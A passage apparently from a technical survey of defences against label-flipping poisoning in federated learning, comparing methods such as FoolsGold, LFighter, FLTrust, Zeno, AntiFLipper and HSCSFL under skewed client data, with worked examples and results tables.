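|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied honest clients, two flippers | 0°, 60°, 120° | 0.5 each | 200°, 205° | 0.004 each |
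| Lone flipper | 0°, 60°, 120° | 0.5 each | 200° | 0.83 |
| Lone flipper, two honest clients with near-identical skew | 0°, 5°, 120° | 0.004, 0.004, 0.83 | 200° | 0.83 |

The rule works in the first case. In the second, no other client resembles the flipper, so the flipper gets the largest weight. In the third, the two similar honest clients lose nearly all their influence, and the flipper gets half of the total weight, twice its share under plain averaging.

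IID data on an easy dataset resemble the third case, because all honest clients are alike. On IID MNIST with 100 clients, Jebreel and colleagues found that FoolsGold failed as soon as any attackers relabelled 7s as 1s, with an attack success rate close to 100%. It did better at α = 1, where the honest clients differed more. It failed again when each client held one digit, because the ten clients with the same digit sent similar updates.

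Skew therefore helps FoolsGold only if it makes each client different from all the others, and even then it may not help. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold generally worked on IID data, where the varied images already made honest updates differ, but did much worse at α = 1. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to all the output-layer gradients becoming so diverse that the attack no longer changed them much.

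### Clustering the two most active output rows

Jebreel and colleagues' own method from 2022 also uses the output layer, but first narrows it down to two rows. For IID and mildly skewed data, each round has five steps:

1. The server measures the length of every client's gradient in each output row.
2. It adds up the lengths over all clients and takes the two rows with the largest totals as the likely source and target classes.
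3. It divides the clients into two clusters by their gradients in those rows, using k-means, which assigns each client to the nearer of two cluster centres.
4. It computes a score for both clusters and discards the one with the lower score.
5. It takes a plain average of the other clients' updates.

The score favours clusters that are large and loose:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{clients in the cluster}}{\text{all clients}} \times \text{average largest angle}$$

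For each client in a cluster, the server finds the largest angle between that client's gradient and any other gradient in the cluster, then averages these angles. The method therefore assumes that honest clients are similar enough to group together, but less similar than the flippers, whose common goal makes their cluster denser.

The table applies the score to two constructed cases with 20 clients.

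| Case | Cluster | Clients | Average largest angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | Honest | 15 | 60° | 45 |
| IID | Flippers | 5 | 20° | 5 |
| Skewed | Honest clients favouring 5 and 8 | 5 | 15° | 3.75 |
| Skewed | 13 other honest clients and two flippers | 15 | 100° | 75 |

On IID data, the server discards the flippers. It would also discard them if each cluster had ten clients, because the angles would then determine which cluster it discards. In the skewed case, five honest clients with near-identical data form the smaller and denser cluster, so the server discards them and keeps both flippers.

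A lone flipper is easy to exclude if k-means puts it in a cluster by itself, since a cluster of one has no angles and scores zero, but an honest client alone in a cluster also scores zero. The server can also miss a lone flipper by choosing the wrong rows. Suppose the flipper has a gradient of length 0.6 in rows 5 and 8, and the honest clients' opposing gradients add another 0.6, for a total of 1.2. If 19 honest clients each have a gradient of length 0.1 in rows 3 and 9, because skew has made those digits hard to learn, the total there is 1.9. The server then picks rows 3 and 9 and clusters the clients by digits whose labels the flipper hasn't changed.

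When each client holds one class, the server instead picks two rows per client and applies HDBSCAN, a clustering method that determines the number of clusters automatically and marks isolated points as outliers. Clients with the same class should form one cluster. If the average updates of two clusters have their largest gradient in the same row, the server treats the smaller cluster as the flippers and discards it, along with all outliers. This requires fewer flippers than honest clients with the target class, and at least two clients per class, because an honest client that is the only holder of its class counts as an outlier.

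The server must know which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest plotting the gradients, asking clients which classes they hold, or inferring the classes from the signs of the bias gradients. The signs work well when a client has a single class, but can mislead when it has several. A client's bias gradient for a class is the average probability that the model gives the class minus the class's share of the client's data. If 2.5% of a client's examples are 5s and the model gives 5 an average probability of 3%, the gradient is +0.005, and its positive sign wrongly suggests that the client has no 5s.

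### Results for clustering and FoolsGold

Jebreel and colleagues tested shares of malicious clients from 0% to 50%, using 100 clients for MNIST and 20 each for CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They found that clustering was robust on all three datasets at every share. When each MNIST client held only one digit, clustering excluded no honest clients. Ten clients held each digit, which suits HDBSCAN.

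They also measured how steady source-class accuracy was during training, by dividing its standard deviation over the rounds by its mean. The table shows this ratio, where lower is better.

| Data | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, 30% malicious | FoolsGold, 30% | Clustering, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.11 | 0.24 | 6.89 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, α = 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, one digit per client | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
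| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| IMDB, IID | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

FoolsGold's score of 6.89 is what a model would get if it recognised 7s in only about four of the 200 rounds. IMDB suits FoolsGold best because honest clients' reviews vary, label flippers share a goal, and the whole output layer is relevant to the attack when there are only two classes.

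Clustering came close to the performance of averaging without an attack in every row except MNIST at α = 1. But the experiments did not test levels of skew between mild skew and one class per client, so it is unclear which of the two procedures a server should use in that range.

### LFighter under stronger skew

LFighter (2024), the successor to this method, also discards small, dense clusters of gradients. Peng and colleagues call it the state of the art against label poisoning in federated learning, but say it works well only when clients have similar data. Their MNIST experiments, in which one client in ten applied the reversed remapping to a varying share of its labels, fill part of the gap.

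| α | Averaging, no false labels | LFighter, no false labels | LFighter, 40% flipped | LFighter, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.7% | 86.2% | 88.6% | 93.7% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.01 | 94.6% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 81.6% |

LFighter weakens under strong skew, mostly because it excludes honest clients. At α = 0.05 and below, it loses about eight or nine points when no client has flipped any labels. When the malicious client flips all its labels, LFighter still reaches about 94% down to α = 0.03.

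The likely explanation is that in the 2022 procedure, k-means always produces two clusters and the server always discards one, even if all clients are honest. This has little effect when every client holds every digit. At α = 0.01, each digit is concentrated on very few clients, so discarding one client can remove a digit from training. Losing one digit entirely would leave accuracy at about 85%, close to LFighter's 86.8%. Discarding a client does no harm if it is the flipper and other clients hold enough examples of its digits.

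A server that uses LFighter but is rarely attacked would therefore discard honest updates in most rounds. It could discard fewer by removing a cluster only when the two clusters are clearly separated, but on skewed data honest clients can also form clearly separated clusters.

### Trust scores and mixtures

Some newer methods reduce a suspicious client's weight instead of excluding it. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) describes one of these, FLGT (2025), which builds a trust signal from the similarity of clients' last-layer updates. The server uses this signal to identify and rescale suspicious updates. This requires honest clients' last-layer updates to be similar enough to set a common standard. Honest clients that share an unusual data skew could therefore lose influence, and a flipper could gain trust by resembling an honest client that favours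 the target class.

Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, allow for several groups of honest clients. They describe the updates with a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records its spread. They measure an update's distance from a cluster relative to that spread:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

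In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the centre. A lone flipper can stand out as an outlier, but a larger group can form its own cluster and look like honest clients with unusual data. Soomro and colleagues report that their model recognised intrusions with up to 99.01% accuracy on N-BaIoT, a dataset of network traffic, in experiments with up to half of the clients malicious. This is weak evidence about flipped labels, because the figure doesn't measure how accurately the detector finds malicious clients and comes from an attack they call same-model poisoning.

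*AntiFLipper* (2025) departs further from working with the updates alone, since it enlists the clients in the defence.

### Peer-relative screening

Shrestha and Joshi's own method combines a comparison of updates with a test on 1,000 clean images. For each update, the server first measures $g_i$, the change in accuracy on these images when it applies that update alone to the global model. Rejecting every update that lowers accuracy would exclude many honest clients with skewed data, so the server compares $g_i$ with the other updates in the round:

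$$z_i = \frac{g_i - m}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

Here $m$ is the median change, and MAD is the median distance from $m$. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed values.

Suppose updates from eight honest clients change the accuracy by 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.4, −0.6 and −1.0 percentage points, and updates from two flippers change it by −6 and −8. A rule that rejected any update that lowered accuracy would reject five honest clients. The median change is −0.35 and the MAD is 0.40, so the worst honest client has $z = -1.1$ and the flippers have $z = -9.5$ and $z = -12.9$. The server rejects updates with $z$ below −3.5, so it keeps all eight honest clients and rejects both flippers.

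The second test uses only the updates. Let $c_i$ be the cosine of the angle between update $i$ and the coordinate-wise median of all updates, and $r_i$ the update's length divided by the median length. The server computes

$$D_i = \frac{1 + c_i}{2} \, e^{-\max(0,\; r_i - 1.5)}$$

and requires $D_i \ge 0.55$. An update of ordinary length passes if $c_i$ is at least 0.1, which means an angle of at most 84 degrees. One that points exactly along the median passes if it is at most 2.1 times the median length. An honest client with rare classes can fail either condition.

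The server combines the accepted updates with a trimmed mean, weighted by a trust score that also depends on each client's earlier behaviour. Shrestha and Joshi tested this on MNIST with 50 clients, ten of which took part in each of 100 rounds, and averaged the results over five runs. Ten of the 50 clients were malicious and used the shifted remapping, in which $b$ becomes $b + 1$.

| Method | Accuracy, α = 0.5 | Accuracy, α = 0.1 | Flipped updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
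|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8% | 79.6% | All | All |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% | All | All |
| Trust weights only | 98.4% | 96.4% | All | All |
| Trust weights and screening | 98.4% | 95.3% | 4.2%, then 11.5% | 90.3%, then 76.9% |

In the last row, the first acceptance rate is for α = 0.5 and the second for α = 0.1. With stronger skew, the server rejects more honest updates and accepts more malicious ones. Since only a fifth of the clients are malicious, these rates imply that about 29% of the rejected updates are honest at α = 0.5 and about 51% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, trust weights gave slightly higher accuracy without screening, because the server kept the honest clients and gave the malicious ones little weight. Shrestha and Joshi argue that explicit rejection is still useful where an accepted update earns a reward. With no attack at α = 0.5, screening rejected about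 10% of honest updates and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

Plain averaging's accuracy at α = 0.5 had a standard deviation of 33 points across the five runs, so the mean accuracy is only a rough guide. The attack was also easy to detect, because a client with only false labels lowers accuracy on every class. A client that relabels only 5s as 8s can directly lower accuracy on balanced clean images by at most about ten points, and often by much less. The comparison with other clients fails if half or more of a round's clients are malicious. With ten clients chosen at random from 50, this happens in about 2% of rounds.

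### How the methods handle the same two cases

The methods were tested against different attacks, on different datasets and with different degrees of skew, so their accuracies cannot be used to rank them. The table instead compares how each method would treat a single client that flips labels and a minority of honest clients whose data are skewed in nearly the same way.

| Method | What honest clients must be like | Lone flipper | Honest minority with near-identical skew |
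|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | One group | Easily hidden | Can look like flippers |
| FoolsGold | All different | Keeps its weight | Loses most of its weight |
| Clustering, LFighter | A larger, looser group than the flippers | Excluded if isolated in the right rows | Excluded if it forms the smaller, denser cluster |
| Gaussian mixture | One or more compact groups | Can stand out | Can pass as a group, as can flippers |
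| Peer-relative screening | Similar in their effect on clean images, and roughly in direction | Excluded if it lowers accuracy enough | Excluded if it points too far from the median |

The problem in the last column is the hardest to fix, because a detector that uses only similarity cannot distinguish five flippers from five honest clients whose updates look the same. Comparing only the relevant output rows helps if flipped and honest updates differ there, but under strong skew they may not. With clean images, the server can test whether a client's model still recognises the source class, which similarity cannot show.

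## Scoring and selecting clients with clean data on the server

A server with reference data, meaning examples it knows are correctly labeled, can measure how an update changes the model's predictions. This resolves the earlier two-worlds case, in which honest clients with a rare class and label flippers send the same numbers, as long as the reference data include the classes involved. The server also no longer needs an honest majority, because it judges updates against the reference data instead of against other clients' updates.

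The server can use its scores to weight updates or to select them. Weighting gives each update a share of the average that depends on its score, so an honest client with a poor score still contributes something. Selection discards updates with poor scores, which removes a flipper completely but also any honest client that scores badly.

### How FLTrust weights updates

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train the global model on its own reference data in every round, as if it were a client. This produces a server update $g_0$. Each client update $g_i$ then receives a trust score, the cosine of its angle to $g_0$, with negative values set to zero:

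$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The server rescales every client update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

If the server takes a single training step, $g_0$ points in the direction in which the loss on the reference data falls fastest. A short step along $g_i$ then lowers that loss if the cosine between $g_i$ and $g_0$ is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative.

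Suppose the server update is (2, 0), which has length 2, and two clients send these updates:

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| B | (−6, −8) | 10 | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, −1.6) |

Plain averaging gives (−1, −2.5), which points away from the server update. FLTrust gives client B zero weight and returns (1.6, 1.2). If B sent (6, −8) instead, its cosine similarity to the server update would be 0.6. B would get 43% of the weight, although its update is twice as long as A's, and the result would be (1.43, 0).

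Setting negative scores to zero is essential. With the original update from B, the weights 0.8 and −0.6 would add up to 0.2, and dividing by that sum would give (10, 9.6), almost seven times the length of the server update. When Cao and colleagues left this step out on skewed MNIST data, the error rate was 28% without an attack and 90% under label flipping. With the full method, it was 5% in both cases.

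Their main experiments used 100 reference examples with the same class proportions as the clients' combined data. A fifth of the clients reversed all their labels. For the three image datasets in the table, half of each class's examples went to one group of ten clients and the rest to the other groups. HAR contains smartphone movement data from 30 people, each treated as a client. The table shows the share of test examples the model misclassified.

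| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging | Krum | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4% | 6% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 14% | 15% | 21% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 21% | 56% | 45% | 18% |
| HAR | 3% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 4% |

FLTrust stayed within two points of averaging without an attack. Krum's high error on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to the skew, since it was already 54% without an attack. Cao and colleagues prove that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible one is bounded for any number of malicious clients. But the proof assumes that the clients' data and the reference data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover skewed data.

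### Why FLTrust favours clients with balanced data

FLTrust did much worse in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the model recognised none of the 5s on skewed data. Their set-up differed in that they drew 90% of each client's data from its favoured digits, had the attackers flip a single class, and trained for 100 rounds instead of 2,000.

The attackers lost all their weight by round 90 on IID data, but on skewed data they together still held 10% of the weight in round 100. Li and colleagues explain that the cosine depends heavily on a client's class proportions, so clients with balanced data keep receiving large weights and clients with unusual data keep receiving small ones.

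A simplified calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose each of ten digits contributes a gradient of the same length, all at right angles to one another, and the reference data are balanced. If $\pi_c$ is the share of digit $c$ in an honest client's data, its cosine with the server update is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10 \sum_c \pi_c^2}}$$

This equals 1 for balanced data and 0.50 for a client with 45% each of two digits. For flippers, suppose that relabelled 5s at first give a gradient of normal length, at right angles to all the others. Later, when the model has learned the true labels, this gradient is 20 times as long as a clean one and points in the opposite direction to the gradient from correctly labelled 5s.

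| Client | Trust score, early | Trust score, late |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, balanced data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Honest, favours two digits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flips its 5s, balanced data | 0.90 | 0 |
| Flips its 5s, favours two other digits | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Early in training, a flipper with balanced data receives nearly twice the weight of an honest client with skewed data. Its weight later drops to zero, as the attackers' weights did on IID data. The flipper with skewed data holds too few 5s for the false labels to dominate its update, so it keeps about two thirds of the weight of an honest client with skewed data. If 5 were one of the digits it holds most of, its score would also fall to zero.

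The late column applies only if the global model still recognises 5s. Once the model has learned the false labels, those labels produce small gradients, and it becomes even harder to exclude the flippers by the direction of their gradients.

### Selecting updates by their effect on the loss

The server can also measure the effect of an update directly. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each client's gradient $u$ by how much it lowers the loss on reference data, minus a penalty for its length:

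$$\text{score}(u) = f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $f_r$ is the loss on a few reference examples, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. The server discards the $b$ gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, where $b$ must be at least the number of malicious clients. The penalty favors short gradients because they do less harm if they are bad. With $\rho = 0.0005$, a gradient of length 3 that lowers the loss by 0.05 scores 0.0455, while one of length 10 that lowers it by 0.08 scores 0.03.

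Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, using attacks that included remapping the labels in reverse order. They report that Zeno converged better than averaging, the median and Krum when malicious clients outnumbered honest ones. The server drew fresh reference examples after the gradients arrived, so an attacker could not tailor its gradient to them.

The server used only four reference examples per round. That can be enough to catch a client whose labels are all false, but a client that flips the labels of just one of ten classes is harder to catch. Four random examples include that class in only about 34% of rounds, so the server does not test it in the other rounds.

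Discarding honest clients also weakens the method's guarantee. When clients hold different data, Xie and colleagues' bound on the remaining gradient contains a term of order $b/n$, the share of clients discarded. This term remains however long training runs, even if no client is malicious. Their proof for clients with different data also assumes that the server holds the entire training dataset, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

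*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes two filters that the server applies before a robust aggregation rule. One removes the client models that most increase the global model's error rate on clean validation data, and the other removes those that lead to a large loss. Cao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the filters, write that using clean data this way is ineffective in many cases.

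### How an overall score misses a flipper

Destroying a model's accuracy on one of ten equally common classes lowers its overall accuracy by at most ten points. The models of honest clients with skewed data can easily differ by more than that, because local training improves a model on the classes a client holds and makes it worse on the others. The values in the next table are illustrative.

| Client's model after local training | Accuracy by digit | Overall accuracy |
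|---|---|---|
| Honest, balanced data | 90% on every digit | 90% |
| Flips its 5s, otherwise balanced data | 0% on 5, 90% on the others | 81% |
| Honest, favours 0 and 1 | 98% on 0 and 1, 70% on the others | 76% |

If the server keeps the two most accurate models, it keeps the label flipper's model and discards the one from the honest client with skewed data. A stricter accuracy threshold does not help, because any threshold that excludes the flipper's model also excludes that honest client's model.

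The loss can separate the two better, since a confident mistake raises it sharply. If the flipper's model gives the correct class a probability of 1% on every 5, the loss on those images is 4.6, which adds 0.46 to the average. But if the honest client's model gives the correct class a probability of only 50% on the eight digits it rarely sees, those digits add 0.55, and the honest client again looks worse. The server can tell these clients apart by measuring accuracy separately for each class.

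### Selecting clients for speed

Client selection is also used for purposes other than security. According to Li and colleagues, several recent methods select clients to speed up training while keeping the model accurate. One way is to prefer clients whose data gives the global model a high loss, since the model has the most left to learn from them.

Preferring clients with high loss could favour label flippers. Suppose the global model gives the correct digit a probability of 98% and each wrong one at most 1%. A correctly labelled image then has a loss of 0.02 and a mislabelled one a loss of at least 4.6. An honest client with balanced data has an average loss of 0.02, compared with about 0.48 for a client that flips one digit in ten, so the server would choose the flipper first. This follows from the definition of the loss, but experiments would have to show how much harm it does in practice.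 The flipper would lose its advantage once the global model had learned the false labels, because its loss would then fall.

An honest client with a rare class can have a high loss because its labels, though correct, are new to the model. Methods that select clients to speed up training treat a high loss as a sign of useful data, but a defence may treat it as a sign of attack.

### AntiFLipper and accuracy reported by clients

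AntiFLipper (2025) uses this signal for defence and needs no reference data. At the start of each round, every client measures the global model's accuracy on its own labelled training data and reports this figure to the server along with its trained model. The assumption is that honest clients dominate the global model, so it will disagree with flipped labels. The server then takes these steps:

1. It averages the reported accuracies.
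2. It raises a client's trust score if the client's accuracy is above the average and lowers it if it is below. The change is proportional to the squared difference from the average.
3. It flags clients whose trust falls below a threshold and leaves their updates out of the next aggregation.
4. It permanently excludes a client after a set number of flags.
5. It averages the remaining models, weighted by trust.

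Suppose 40% of clients are malicious and report 40% accuracy, while the honest clients report 90%. The average is 70%. The malicious clients are 30 points below it and the honest ones 20 points above, so the gap in trust between the two groups widens every round.

*AntiFLipper* reports tests with 40% of clients malicious, on IID data and on data skewed with a Dirichlet α of 1. The server flagged every malicious client and no honest ones by round 11 on MNIST and round 18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on the skewed data.

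| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| FoolsGold | 3.6% | 56.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.7% | 60.9% |
| LFighter | 96.8% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 96.8% | 68.2% |

Aggregation on CIFAR-10 took the server 48 milliseconds per round, compared with 449 for LFighter. Measuring accuracy added an estimated 11% to each client's training computation, or about 1% if the client measured it on only a tenth of its data. On IID CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.8% with the smaller sample. Less information should not improve a defence by nearly five points, so differences of this size between methods may be due to chance.

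The attack was also easy to detect because the malicious clients changed several classes, and the global model's accuracy on their labels soon fell to nearly zero. A client that relabels only its 5s would report 81% accuracy when clients with correct labels report 90%. If a quarter of the clients do this, the average is about 88%. An honest client with difficult data that reports 75% would then lose more than three times as much trust per round as the flippers. *AntiFLipper* acknowledges that honest clients with severe skew may look the same as flippers, and its experiments do not cover skew stronger than α = 1.

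The defence also depends on clients reporting their accuracy honestly. A client that flips labels but follows the protocol reveals its own low accuracy, but one that can alter its report can claim any accuracy. If four of ten clients falsely report 100% and the six honest ones report 80%, the average is 88%. The server then raises its trust in the attackers and lowers it in every honest client. The method therefore needs software on the device that protects the report from tampering.

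A single accuracy figure reveals something about a client's data. Adding random noise can limit this, but it also makes the figure less useful to the server. For a client with 600 examples, noise averaging 1.7 percentage points gives a privacy loss (the ε of differential privacy) of 0.1 per round. Over 200 rounds, the loss can add up to 20, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

### The cost of reference data

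How much reference data the server needs depends on what it measures. FLTrust needs only a general direction for the model update, and Cao and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough on MNIST, with only slight improvements at 500. A model trained on the 100 examples alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the clients still contributed most of what the model learned.

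Measuring accuracy on a single class takes more data. With 100 balanced examples, each digit has ten, and a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of more than nine percentage points. Li and colleagues use a balanced set equal to 5% of the training data, or 3,000 images for MNIST. This gives 300 images per digit and reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

The reference data must also resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the 100 reference examples from one class. The table shows FLTrust's error rates on skewed client data.

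| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, label flipping | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| 60% | 8% | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| 80% | 11% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias in the reference data does little harm, but at 80% bias the defence has an error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, which is no better than guessing. On MNIST, the same bias makes label flipping much more harmful. *XFED* (2026) reports a similar pattern for forged updates on the Purchase dataset, where biased reference data lowered accuracy without an attack and made FLTrust more vulnerable.

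A server may not know whether its reference data are biased, because it cannot see the clients' data. If the reference data contain no examples of a class, the server cannot distinguish honest clients that hold that class from label-flipping clients by testing their models on the reference data.

Collecting clean data can be cheap for simple tasks. Cao and colleagues suggest hiring people to label digits, and report that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. This avoids taking data from users, but employees may not type like the public. For medical records or bank transactions, clean and representative examples can be as private as the data that federated learning is supposed to leave with the clients. Nguyen and colleagues, discussing defences for federated learning on graphs, call it unrealistic to assume a clean validation set. Data from the internet or a dishonest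 employee can also be poisoned, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may then fail.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation computes the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any single update to the server. In a simple version, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel in the sum. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 17, the first sends 3 + 17 = 20 and the second sends 5 − 17 = −12. The server can compute the sum, 8, but not either client's update.

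The survey *Federated Learning* (2022) treats this invisibility as a protection against model poisoning and recommends combining it with anomaly detection. It also lists rejecting models that raise the global model's error rate or loss as a defence. But secure aggregation protects honest clients' privacy by hiding every client's update, including a flipper's, so the server cannot score individual updates by cosine, loss or accuracy.

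AntiFLipper is a partial exception, because its trust scores come from separate accuracy reports. A server could exclude clients with low trust scores and securely add up the other clients' updates. But weighting those updates by trust would require each client to multiply its update by the assigned weight before masking it, and the server could not check that the client had done so.

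## The class-wise risk and accuracy score

An honest client with skewed data can have lower overall accuracy on reference data than a client that flips the labels of one class. Honest Score Client Selection Federated Learning (HSCSFL), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore scores clients class by class and gives the most weight to the classes the global model currently classifies worst.

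### How HSCSFL selects clients

Before training starts, the server collects reference data with equal numbers of examples of every class. Each round then has five steps:

1. Clients train the global model and return their updates as usual.
2. The server applies each client's update separately and measures the resulting model's accuracy on every class. For client $i$, this gives the accuracy vector, with one entry $a_{i,c}$ for each class $c$.
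3. The server measures the global model's own accuracy on each class, $A_c$, and subtracts it from one. The results form the risk vector, with entries $r_c = 1 - A_c$.
4. The server computes each client's honest score, the dot product of the two vectors:

$$S_i = \sum_{c} a_{i,c}\, r_c$$

5. The server keeps a preset share of clients, those with the highest scores, and takes a plain average of their updates.

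Li and colleagues use the symbol $p\%$ for both the share of clients that are malicious and the share that the server keeps. If five of 20 clients are malicious, the server can keep at most 15 without including a malicious one.

All clients in a round share the same risk vector, so dividing every score by the total risk doesn't change the ranking. It turns each score into a weighted average of the client's class accuracies. If every class has the same risk, clients are ranked by overall accuracy.

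The risks come from the global model, so a class gains weight only after its accuracy has fallen. Li and colleagues accept this delay. They want the server to notice a successful attack at once and exclude the attackers over the next few rounds.

### An example with three classes

Li and colleagues illustrate the score with four clients and three classes. The global model's accuracies are 24%, 55% and 57%, so the risks are 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. They give the accuracy vectors of two of the clients:

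| Client | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Overall accuracy | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.727 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.727 | 1.09 |

The score of client 1 is 0.71 × 0.76 + 0.82 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.43 = 1.19. Overall accuracy does not distinguish client 1 from client 4, but client 4 is much weaker on class 1, which has the highest risk. Dividing the scores by the total risk of 1.64 gives weighted accuracies of 72.4% for client 1 and 66.4% for client 4. The server keeps two of the four clients and excludes client 4.

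Li and colleagues call client 4 the more suspicious of the two, yet its model is more accurate than the global model on every class, including class 1, where it reaches 41% compared with 24%. Because the honest score compares clients only with one another, a client can improve the weakest class and still be excluded.

### Why flippers should score lower

Li and colleagues argue that label flippers cannot avoid a low score. Suppose an attack on class $m$ succeeds, and $m$ becomes the class with the lowest global accuracy. In the next round, each client's score consists of a part from class $m$ and a part from all the other classes. If honest and malicious clients are about equally accurate on the other classes, those parts cancel, and the difference between an honest client's score and a flipper's is

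$$S_{\text{honest}} - S_{\text{flipper}} \approx r_m \,(a_{\text{honest},m} - a_{\text{flipper},m})$$

The difference is positive because training on flipped labels lowers a model's accuracy on class $m$. It is also large compared with differences on other classes, because $r_m$ is the highest risk.

As a defence, the argument rests on four premises:

- The attacked class has the lowest global accuracy.
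- Honest and malicious clients are equally accurate on the other classes.
- The server knows the malicious share.
- The reference data are clean for the attacked class.

### Is the attacked class the weakest?

On MNIST, the attacked class had the highest risk, because Li and colleagues chose to attack the digit their model classified worst. On Fashion-MNIST, they had the attackers relabel sandals (class 5) as bags (class 8). In their baseline, which used plain averaging on IID data without an attack, accuracy was 66% on sandals, 64% on pullovers and 40% on shirts (class 6). Shirts therefore had the highest risk before the attack began, and pullovers also had a higher risk than sandals.

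If the global model is still intact and a flipper would otherwise have matched its accuracy, a fall in the flipper's accuracy on a class from $A_c$ to zero lowers its score by $A_c(1 - A_c)$. This loss is small for the classes on which the model is most accurate. The table shows the loss at the baseline accuracies and the gain in accuracy on shirts that the flipper would need to offset it.

| Attacked class | Baseline accuracy | Risk | Score lost by the flipper | Extra points on shirts to offset it |
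|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals | 66% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 37 |
| T-shirts | 77% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30 |
| Trousers | 92% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 12 |

A label-flipping client that holds many shirts could easily be 12 points more accurate on shirts than an honest client that holds few. It could then ruin its accuracy on trousers and still rank as high as the honest client. With unweighted accuracy, it would need to be 92 points better on shirts, so the risk weights help the attacker in this case.

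The weights change once the attack takes effect. If accuracy on sandals falls to zero, their risk rises to 1 and the flipper's loss grows to 0.66. Even perfect accuracy on shirts would offset only 0.36 of that. But sandals overtake shirts as the riskiest class only when accuracy on sandals drops below 40%. An attacker who flips some of the labels and holds accuracy on sandals at 50% would do real harm without making sandals the riskiest class.

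A class can also have low accuracy when nobody is attacking it, as the digit 9 did in Li and colleagues' tests of other defences on skewed data. HSCSFL would treat the 9 as the likely target of an attack. This mistake can be useful because it raises the scores of clients that recognise 9s.

### Are honest and malicious clients equal on the other classes?

If an honest client and a flipper have exactly equal accuracy on every class except the attacked one, the server does not need the risk weights. The honest client then has higher overall accuracy because it is more accurate on the attacked class. Multiplying that difference by a positive risk does not change its sign, so overall accuracy and the honest score both rank honest clients first. The weights can affect the ranking only if the clients' accuracies on the other classes differ at least slightly.

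The weights help most when the differences between honest clients are small and random. Suppose honest clients' accuracies vary independently on each of ten classes, with a standard deviation of five points, and a flipper is 30 points worse on the attacked class. Summing the accuracies without weights puts the flipper 1.9 standard deviations below the honest average. Weighting them by risk, with 0.9 for the attacked class and 0.1 for each of the others, puts the flipper 5.7 standard deviations below it.

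Overall accuracy may be enough to detect a client that flips a large share of all its labels. *BRFID* (2026) tests this on CICIDS2017, a dataset of network traffic for training intrusion detectors, with three clients that hold different subtypes of attack traffic. When one client flips 40% of its labels, its accuracy on a shared test set falls from 99.96% to 97.65%, and when it flips 60%, its accuracy falls to 84.33%. The honest clients' accuracies remain stable. The 16-point drop is easy to see without any weights, but the two-point drop would be hard to see if honest clients also differed by a few points.

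With skewed data, the differences on the other classes can be large. An honest client then outranks a flipper only if

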